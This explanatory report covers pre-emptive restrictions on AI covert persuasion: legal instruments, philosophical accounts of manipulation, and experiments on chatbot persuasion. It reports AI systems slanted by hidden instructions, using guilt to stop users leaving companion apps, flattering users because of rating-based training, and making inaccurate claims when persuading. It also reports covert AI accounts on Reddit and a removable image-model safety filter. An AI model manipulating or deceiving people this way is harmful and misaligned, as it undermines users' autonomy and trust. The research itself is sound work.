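# Restricting dual-use AI capabilities before deployment: covert persuasion and the precedents for pre-emptive bans

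## What it means to restrict a capability in advance

A pre-emptive restriction limits a capability before anyone deploys it, or before its use becomes widespread. The best-known examples are treaties against weapons that armies had not yet fielded. Lawmakers face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI) software that influences people. For example, a company's general-purpose chatbot might be able to shift users' political views without their noticing, even though customers use it for homework and office letters and nobody yet sells it for political persuasion. A legislator who learns of this can write a rule now or wait until a political party or a foreign government uses the chatbot to influence voters.

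This case is close to a real experiment. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot and then, in the role of a city mayor, divide leftover public money among four services. Each person's chatbot was neutral, liberal or conservative, and participants didn't learn which until the end. Republicans who talked with the liberal version moved money out of public safety (an average change of −6.6%), and Democrats who talked with the conservative version moved money towards veterans (+5.5%). The researchers created the slant by putting a hidden instruction in front of each message to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, without building a special model.

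Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, instructed two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5, to argue against the starting positions of most of their 3,208 American participants. People who got no warning moved about 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. That figure is not a clean estimate of persuasion, because a person's first answer usually decided which way the chatbot argued. The evidence on warnings is firmer, because they were randomly assigned. A short notice that chatbots can have instructions to persuade cut the movement by about half. Legislators therefore have milder tools than a ban, though this one left about half the effect in place.

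### Capability, propensity, deployment and use

A system's capability is what it can do when someone tries to make it do so, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Its propensity is how often it does that without being pushed. Deployment means making the system available to users or putting it to work on real people, and use is what a particular person does with it. The company in the example has deployed a chatbot with the capability, but nobody has used it for political persuasion. Its propensity is unknown until someone measures it.

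Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its effect on people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In one condition, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it was given a hidden goal of persuading the person but was not told to manipulate. A comparison group turned over cards that argued one side instead of talking to a model. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference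 between the two versions in the policy conversations. A law that relied on counting manipulative phrases would therefore miss much of a model's ability to change people's minds.

A model's propensity can also matter when nobody is trying to persuade. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models identical requests about paired topics from the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan, and compared the tone and framing of the replies. The models scored between 25.2% and 47.4% on a scale where 100% means even treatment. Each reply may look defensible, and the slant shows only across many of them. Another AI model did the scoring, and the scores measure the text rather than its effect on readers. Still, the results suggest that a rule against deliberate political use would not prevent some one-sided influence.

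Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation, and to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP gives skill at offensive hacking as an example of a capability, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias as examples of propensities.

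### Where a rule can take effect

A rule can apply at any of several points between the first research and the final use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives an AI example for most of these points. The example for possession comes from weapons law, via *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022).

- Research: developers can leave a finding unpublished if wide knowledge of it would do more harm than good.
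- Training: OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, which made the model worse at producing them.
- Possession: the bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to stockpile the weapons as well as to make them.
- Transfer: in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of AI chips to China.
- Release: a developer can let people reach a model only through its own servers and keep back the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
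- Use: a provider can block certain requests and close the accounts of people who break its terms.

A filter that restricts how people use a model works only while the developer controls the model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had public weights, and users of early versions could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Persuasion is especially hard to restrict at the training stage. A developer can remove nude images from a dataset, but there is no comparable set of persuasive material to remove. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which instructions to pack replies with information had the strongest effect. Removing facts and arguments from the training data would make a model useless for almost everything else. The same experiment found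 that persuasiveness depended more on prompting and post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training) than on the model's size. Someone can therefore add much of the capability after release, when rules on research and initial training can no longer prevent it.

### Bans, moratoriums, licences and thresholds

A ban forbids something without an end date, though often only under conditions. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is such a ban, and harmful manipulation is first on its list of prohibited practices, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes techniques that people are not consciously aware of. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that the prohibition applies only where the technique causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It is unclear whether shifting somebody's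 view of housing policy by a few points would count.

A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually with a date or a condition for ending it. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, partly because they expected more accurate airships soon. A moratorium lets states restrict a technology before they settle on a final rule, but it may expire after the technology has become more useful and states are less willing to renew the restriction.

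A licensing system forbids an activity by default, and an authority grants permission case by case. Export controls commonly work this way, with sellers applying to the government before shipping controlled items. For the chatbot, a licensing law might require the company to get a regulator's approval before offering the system to political campaigns, while schools and offices could continue using it freely.

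A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that triggers safeguards or blocks release. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory threshold at Google DeepMind for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, resulting in severe harm. This ability is hard to measure dependably. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, success in one subject did not predict success in another, and results in India mostly differed from those in Britain and America, so a single pass mark would hide much of the variation.

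Lawmakers sometimes measure something easier than the capability itself, such as the computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the resulting duties. A developer can calculate training computation before the model exists, which is an advantage for a rule made in advance. But it seems a poor proxy for persuasive ability if prompting and later tuning matter more than model size.

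### What "before" means

In a seminar at the University of Oxford, Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, distinguished three times at which a weapon can be regulated. *Ex ante* regulation comes before anyone has used the weapon in battle, *in media res* regulation when it is new and in limited use, and *post facto* regulation after wide and sustained use.

Regulation can also be proposed too early to win support. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, argues that the best time to regulate a weapon is a "viability window", when a battle-ready version looks imminent but no army has used one. Governments that had dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction agreed to ban them in 1995, after such weapons had nearly gone on sale.

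This is fairly simple to apply to a weapon, which has a recognisable first use, but a general-purpose model has many first uses. In the opening example, the chatbot is already on the market, so the legislator is too late to act before release. She can still act before it is used for political campaigning, which nobody has yet tried. If the chatbot also slants its everyday answers, as the models that Phan and colleagues tested appear to do, she is regulating something already in wide use. All three timings can apply to the same product at once, so a proposal to act "before deployment" has to specify which deployment.

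Legislators can restrict new models before release and provide for recalls afterwards, as the EU's timetable shows. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them, including by recalling a model, were to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall may still come before a particular misuse. Developers can also release a model in stages. The Code's examples of safeguards include phased access, in which registered users first reach the model through the developer's servers and access widens only after monitoring has gone well, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it.

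The viability window for persuasion may be very short. Turning a prototype weapon into a fielded one takes factories, tests and budgets, which outsiders can often see. But Fisher and colleagues turned a neutral chatbot into a partisan one with a few lines of text. A legislator who waits for signs that a persuasive product is imminent may get no warning she can act on.

### Dual-use and diffuse technologies

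"Dual-use" has two senses. In export law it usually describes items with both civilian and military applications, such as a chip that can run a hospital scanner or guide a missile. In debates about AI and biology it more often describes things that can be used for both good and harm. Persuasive AI is dual-use in both senses, but the opening example concerns the second. A party's chatbot and a public health agency's chatbot are both civilian, so a rule that exempted civilian uses would exempt the case that worries the legislator.

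AI persuasion can also be beneficial. Orchinik and Rand cite experiments in which conversations with chatbots weakened belief in conspiracy theories and reduced scepticism about science. Restricting the capability itself would prevent these uses too. Anderljung and Hazell use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the risk that a restriction prevents more good use than misuse. They accept restrictions on capabilities when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and there is a targeted way to intervene.

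A technology is diffuse when many actors can build, copy or obtain it and it can't be controlled at a few sites. Nuclear weapons are far less diffuse because they need rare material and large plants. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but they don't rule out bans on specific applications. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen, describes AI weapons as "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore" and contrasts them with chemical agents, which inspectors can identify.

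The drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 developers suggests that training the largest models is still concentrated, but tuning smaller ones is not. Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B, a modest model with public weights, on roughly 500 prompts for each of two goals. Its score for even-handed rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. Their method removed slant by giving the highest reward to replies midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Someone who instead rewarded replies close to one of those examples could presumably train a slant in, at about the same cost. Rules for the largest developers would not apply to that person.

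### Treaties bind states, statutes bind firms

A treaty binds the states that join it but usually doesn't bind companies directly, so each member has to pass its own law or change its own conduct to comply. Scharre and Lamberth also count non-binding declarations, customary law and unspoken mutual restraint as arms control, and judge them all by whether states actually hold back. They argue that in wartime, fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies more than international disapproval does. Agreements also become harder to reach as more states have to consent.

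Courts and regulators can enforce a statute against people and firms within a government's reach. The legislator in the example could order the company to add warnings, refuse certain customers or withdraw the chatbot, and could fine it for disobeying. She could do little about a similar model on a server abroad, and even less about a foreign government that ran one. A treaty could cover that government only if it joined, and a government that wants to influence other countries' voters has an obvious reason to stay out.

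## What makes persuasion covert

Persuasion is covert when it changes someone's beliefs, emotions or choices while hiding its source, aim or means from that person. A statute or treaty against covert persuasion has to allow ordinary persuasion by teachers, doctors, campaigners and advertisers, which is mostly open. Philosophers have mostly studied covert persuasion as manipulation, though they disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

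### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, explain the basic terms with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can weigh either one and refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option. If she has no power to sack anyone, she also deceives them, because she causes a false belief. Susser and colleagues count the empty threat as manipulation too, because the staff know that she is pressuring them but are wrong about how.

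Deception is only one way to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells him about recent crashes. Together the reports suggest a danger that the flight doesn't pose, but a rule against false statements would not cover them because each one is true.

"Persuasion" also has a broad sense that covers nearly every way of changing someone's mind, including threats. Researchers who measure only how much an opinion changed are using this broad sense, and their figures don't show whether reasons, pressure or trickery changed it.

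### Who is speaking, what they want and how it works

The source is hidden when people don't know who is addressing them, or don't know that a machine is. For example, a campaign hides the source when it uses software to address people under the name of an invented retired nurse.

Persuasion can have a hidden aim even when its source is known. Participants in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues knew they were talking with a chatbot, but not that it had instructions to lean left or right. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) centres its definition of AI manipulation on a system covertly steering a user towards an objective the user can't see. An "AI-generated" label would not help these users, since it doesn't reveal what the operator wants.

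The means of persuasion can be hidden even when its source and aim are plain. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, on how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt worthless or insecure. Facebook denied that it offered such targeting. A teenager who saw such an advertisement would have known that a company was trying to sell something, but probably not why the advertisement appeared at that moment.

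It is hard to say how much a speaker must reveal about the means of persuasion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reliable assumptions, and that a smoker understands roughly why the picture is there. The influence would be hidden if officials had ordered the warnings because the alcohol industry had bribed them to drive smokers towards drink. This answer is reasonable for cigarette packs, but in the bribery example the influence is hidden because the sponsor and the aim are hidden. The answer is less helpful for chatbots, because people have not yet formed reliable assumptions about what a chatbot knows about them or how its makers trained it.

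### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues think manipulation must be hidden, because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account and resist. They imagine a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. One group of friends sets perfect martinis in front of him. Another group, knowing that he worries about his weight, posts articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. Only the second group manipulates him, even though the articles may be accurate and he makes the better choice. Susser and colleagues add that the hiding must be intentional, so influence that goes unnoticed by accident is not manipulation.

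The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals, whether or not they notice (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards this account as the most significant attempt to clarify the concept of manipulation.

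On such an account, a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it isn't hidden. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel. The father thinks the guilt is appropriate, so Noggle, who judges by the influencer's own standards, would not count this as manipulation. Barnhill does, because she asks whether the influence works against the daughter's interests. Software has no obvious standards of its own, so someone applying Noggle's version to a chatbot would probably have to ask what its developer believed.

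Susser and colleagues reply that open influence isn't manipulation. On their view, if the daughter can't resist, her father has coerced her, and if she can, she has acted on bad reasons. This keeps the definition tidy, but neither description fits well, because her father has not taken away her other options and has hardly reasoned with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further difficulty of nagging and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulative even though both are open. Some philosophers therefore treat pressure as a separate form of manipulation, and others doubt that a single definition is possible.

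Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects to the hidden-influence account for another reason. He gives the example of a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride. If influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, the salesman is no longer manipulating once the buyer sees through the trick, even though the salesman has done nothing differently. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk warns that governments might then prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. Orchinik and Rand's experiment supports this worry, since people still moved towards the chatbot's side after a warning.

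Susser and colleagues give a partial answer by separating manipulation from "manipulative practices". Manipulation requires an effect on the target, whereas a manipulative practice is a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A salesman can therefore use a manipulative practice even if a particular buyer notices what he is doing.

By Klenk's own definition, a person acts manipulatively when he aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons for doing so. He does not have to hide anything. For example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative by this definition if the designers would still have chosen them to keep people in the app even if the reminders had not shown users any reason to meditate. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation*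 he changed the word to "indifference" because "careless" made readers picture lazy people rather than clever schemers.

Klenk accepts that this definition covers a great deal of ordinary selling. He doesn't think all manipulation is wrong, and he suspects that parents often manipulate small children permissibly. A legislator who adopted his definition would therefore need another test to decide which manipulation to forbid.

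### Four tests for a machine

These accounts all describe people who want something. Carroll and colleagues ask what could take the place of that desire in a machine whose designers may never have meant it to manipulate anyone. They consider incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible parts of a definition of manipulation, but don't settle on one combination.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the score used to train it. Researchers can look for this incentive by diagramming what the system decides, what its decisions change and what earns the score. The incentive exists if a path runs from the decisions through a user's state of mind to the score. A video feed trained to increase total viewing over several months has such a path, because changing a user's habits today brings more viewing later. The test requires knowing how the developer trained the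 system, but it doesn't assume that the system has a mind. However, a system may be too weak to exploit an incentive, or may pick up manipulative phrasing from novels and websites without being rewarded for using it.

Intent separates a regular pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for that law, also stresses that this doesn't require human-like reasoning. One version, by Henry Ashton, depends on whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it and benefited from it. Checking foresight means looking inside the model, and researchers have no agreed way to do that. They can instead change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts.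 If a test user stops responding to guilt, a companion app that switches to flattery shows more sign of intent than one that repeats the same line.

Covertness depends on what the user understands. Asking users whether they noticed anything may prompt them to say they did. They may also be mistaken, and even the designers may not know how a model gets its effects. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead measuring how well people understand the system's operation. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their view, someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This definition of coercion is much broader than the one in the dealership example, where the staff had no acceptable alternative.

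Judging whether a system harmed its users requires comparing how they changed with how they would have changed without it. Change from a user's starting point doesn't show harm, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when they read the news. Researchers can try to estimate the change that would have happened without the system, but for a video feed it is unclear what "without" means, since the alternative could be random videos, the newest videos or a competitor's feed. Even with a baseline, somebody has to decide which changes are bad, and for political opinions that is itself a political decision.

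### Six cases

Suppose a campaign's chatbot gives its name and purpose and argues for a housing policy with true facts, while a second bot makes the same argument posing as a local resident. The hidden-influence account counts only against the second bot, because only that one hides its source. Noggle's account also counts against the second bot, since the campaign wants readers to believe something false about the speaker. Both bots may fail Klenk's test, despite the first bot's disclosure, if the campaign picked its facts only because they scored well in trials and didn't care whether they were good reasons.

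Whether a writing assistant with slanted suggestions is manipulative can depend on its maker's intention. On the hidden-influence account, a company that deliberately adds the slant and conceals it is manipulating its users. If the slant came from the training data and nobody chose it, nobody has intentionally hidden anything, though the effect on the user's essay may be the same. Under Noggle's test, oddly, a company that sincerely believed its slant was the truth would not be manipulating anyone, because it would not be trying to make their beliefs fall short of the ideal.

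The companion app appeals to guilt when its user says goodbye. An article republished by the Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, mentions research in which chatbots did this to keep people talking. The user can see the appeal, as in a similar case that Susser and colleagues considered. When drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber tried to log off, Uber sent them messages urging them to stay on the road. Susser and colleagues decided that this was not manipulative, because it was neither hidden nor significantly targeted, but they would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to drivers' unpaid bills. By the same reasoning, a companion that used the same line on everyone would probably not be manipulative, while one that secretly chose its moment by signs of loneliness would be. On Noggle's and Klenk's accounts, even the standard line is manipulative, because users have no reason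 to feel guilty about closing a program, and the designers chose the line to keep users rather than to show them a reason to stay.

A user of the therapy bot who fears flying has agreed that the software may try to change how she feels. Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to influence, and on Noggle's account the bot does nothing wrong by bringing an exaggerated fear closer to the real risk. But *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* describes a hypothetical mental health assistant that uses social stereotypes to influence patients. The user's consent does not cover that, or hints that she should buy a longer subscription.

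A chatbot that flatters its users is the hardest case for accounts of covert persuasion that depend on identifying a manipulator. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings, and if raters prefer praise, training produces more of it. Perhaps nobody at the company wanted this, but the incentive is still easy to identify, because praise affects how users feel and their feelings affect the ratings they give. If the company discovers the flattery and keeps it for the sake of its ratings, it then has an intention that a court could examine.

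| Case | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Careless influence | The four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled chatbot, true facts | No | No, unless the selection misleads | Yes, if the campaign ignored whether the facts were good reasons | Incentive if trained to persuade; not covert |
| Unlabelled bot, same argument | Yes | Yes, about the speaker | Yes, on the same condition | Incentive if trained to persuade; covert |
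| Slanted writing assistant | Yes, if deliberate | Only if the company thinks the slant misleading | Yes, if deliberate | Covert; incentive and intent depend on the slant's origin |
| Companion using guilt | No, unless secretly targeted | Yes | Yes | Incentive if trained for long sessions; mostly open |
| Therapy bot with consent | No, within what the user agreed to | No, if it corrects an exaggerated fear | Depends why the designers chose the methods | Incentive to influence; open; harm unlikely |
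| Model trained into flattery | No, unless the company knowingly keeps it | No, without an attempt | Unclear whether a model can have an aim | Clear incentive; intent uncertain; often covert |

### What a court or auditor could apply

Each definition requires different evidence. A judge applying Noggle's would have to decide which emotions suit a situation and what the influencer thought about it. Klenk's depends on why designers chose a feature, which internal messages and trial results might show. A court applying Susser and colleagues' full definition of manipulation would have to establish both the influencer's intention and the effect on the target. Their idea of a manipulative practice is easier to apply because it depends only on what a reasonable person should have expected.

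The source and the aim are the easiest of the three hidden things to check. An auditor can compare what users were told with contracts, account records and the instructions given to the model. The means are harder to check, since the developer may not understand them either. A rule limited to intentional hiding would probably miss both the companion's standard guilt appeal and the unplanned flattery. Lawmakers could cover both by naming particular practices or examining which behavior training rewards, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The law already varies on whether intent is required. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

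Personalisation also makes the reasonable-person standard harder to use. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that the standard fails when a company aims a message at one individual at one moment of the day. The relevant question is then how the message would affect that person, and a company that generates a different version for every user may be unable to monitor every version or recover it later.

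## How persuasive AI systems have become

Whether a rule against covert persuasion would still be pre-emptive depends on how persuasive AI systems already are. Most experiments test open persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a position and a survey measures how much people's views change. Researchers have less often tested persuasion that hides its source, aim or means, and they have very little evidence from settings other than surveys.

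### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the models' only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, people's final agreement with the position was about 8.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

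Extra training can make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one. Researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average from the method.

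A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasiveness, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

Models also moved people further when they were instructed to supply facts and evidence, by 2.3 points more than models given the basic instruction, a gain of 27%. Some techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

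Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method the researchers tried added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Some popular claims are much higher. The article republished by the Daily Maverick puts the advantage of personalised messages at 65% without naming a study.

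Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive exchanges, but in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The 2025 sample was large enough to reveal differences that a smaller experiment could miss, so conversation probably helps, at least when people stay in it.

The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to use facts and evidence. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly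 more persuasive. It seems more likely that models that produce many claims quickly also make more mistakes. If so, a rule against false statements would leave much of their persuasive power in place.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instructions, training and personalisation. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

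### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who persuade others competitively or professionally. Across four experiments, 6,923 online participants exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

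Compared with that control group, ordinary online workers moved opinions on British policy by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and spending about eight paid hours preparing. The models moved opinions by about 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments, and none of the 275 human persuaders in those experiments had an estimated effect above that average.

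The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had trained for about eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. That training had not significantly improved the debaters' own results. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

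In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Donations are better evidence than survey answers because people gave up money, although they could lose at most £1.

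### Voters and conspiracy theories

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and they ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The chatbots strengthened existing support slightly and had a larger effect on opponents. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

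That is much less than the shifts on policy questions, perhaps because people have firmer views about presidential candidates than about individual policies. Facts about policy again worked better than talk about personality. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, despite instructions to use factual arguments.

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present about two months later. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a person, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines. But in 2026, Costello and co-authors reported that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

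### Hidden instructions

Many of these experiments hid something from the participants, but few measured how much the hiding mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, with 1,500 British adults and a model called gpt-5.6-terra, which was instructed to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that goal. Participants saw either no notice, a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, or the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions.

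People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, those who saw only the label moved 13.1, and those who had read the instructions moved 6.3. These figures measure change from each person's own starting point, and there was no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, so the differences between the groups are more reliable than the totals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose 60 issues on which an earlier experiment had produced large shifts.

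The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked with a chatbot. They also knew that it spoke for a campaign promoting the policy, yet reading its instructions still halved the effect. Orchinik and Rand got a similar result with a short warning. Concealing instructions can therefore make a chatbot considerably more persuasive, at least in a first encounter. People may pay less attention to such notices after seeing many of them.

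### Writing assistants and advertising

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions changed the opinions expressed in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) adds that writers often don't notice such effects, and that even an assistant that avoids being openly political has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest.

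Hidden advertising is easier to study than hidden political persuasion because researchers can count what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, participants tried to name the books that the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of their answers that were correct, or zero if they noticed no bias.

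| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade; readers saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

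Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. Compared with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, open encouragement added about 34 percentage points and concealed encouragement added about 14. A company that wants to avoid notice may therefore lose more than half of the added effect, though it would still sell many more sponsored books than the search engine did.

The warning and labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, unlike the disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. This may be because shoppers expect some advertising and don't mind it if they like the book. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted and offered readers a dollar in place of their book, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

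Software may detect advertising that people miss. In *JU-NLP at Touché*, Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built programs that scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect, at detecting advertisements in chatbot answers. But the programs were tested on a standard set of examples, and a real advertiser could keep changing its wording until the detector failed.

### Emotional appeals and manipulative tactics

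Companion apps offer users a simulated friend or partner, and many earn more when conversations last longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with popular companion apps and then said goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 simulated farewells with an emotional tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

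In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People usually write little at that point, so this may mean only a few extra messages. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to leave the app for good, which gives companies some reason to avoid the crudest versions. But the study found that people said goodbye most often in the longest conversations, so the tactics may mainly reach the heaviest users.

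The Google DeepMind experiments described earlier looked at actions as well as opinions. After discussing public policy, finance or health with the model, participants could make a commitment in principle and then commit money. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour. However, they thought it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they measured small and fairly harmless changes. Researchers therefore can't directly test the severely harmful manipulation that most worries lawmakers and developers.

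### The bots on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. They ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to a commenter who has changed their view. The Decoder reported that over about four months the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

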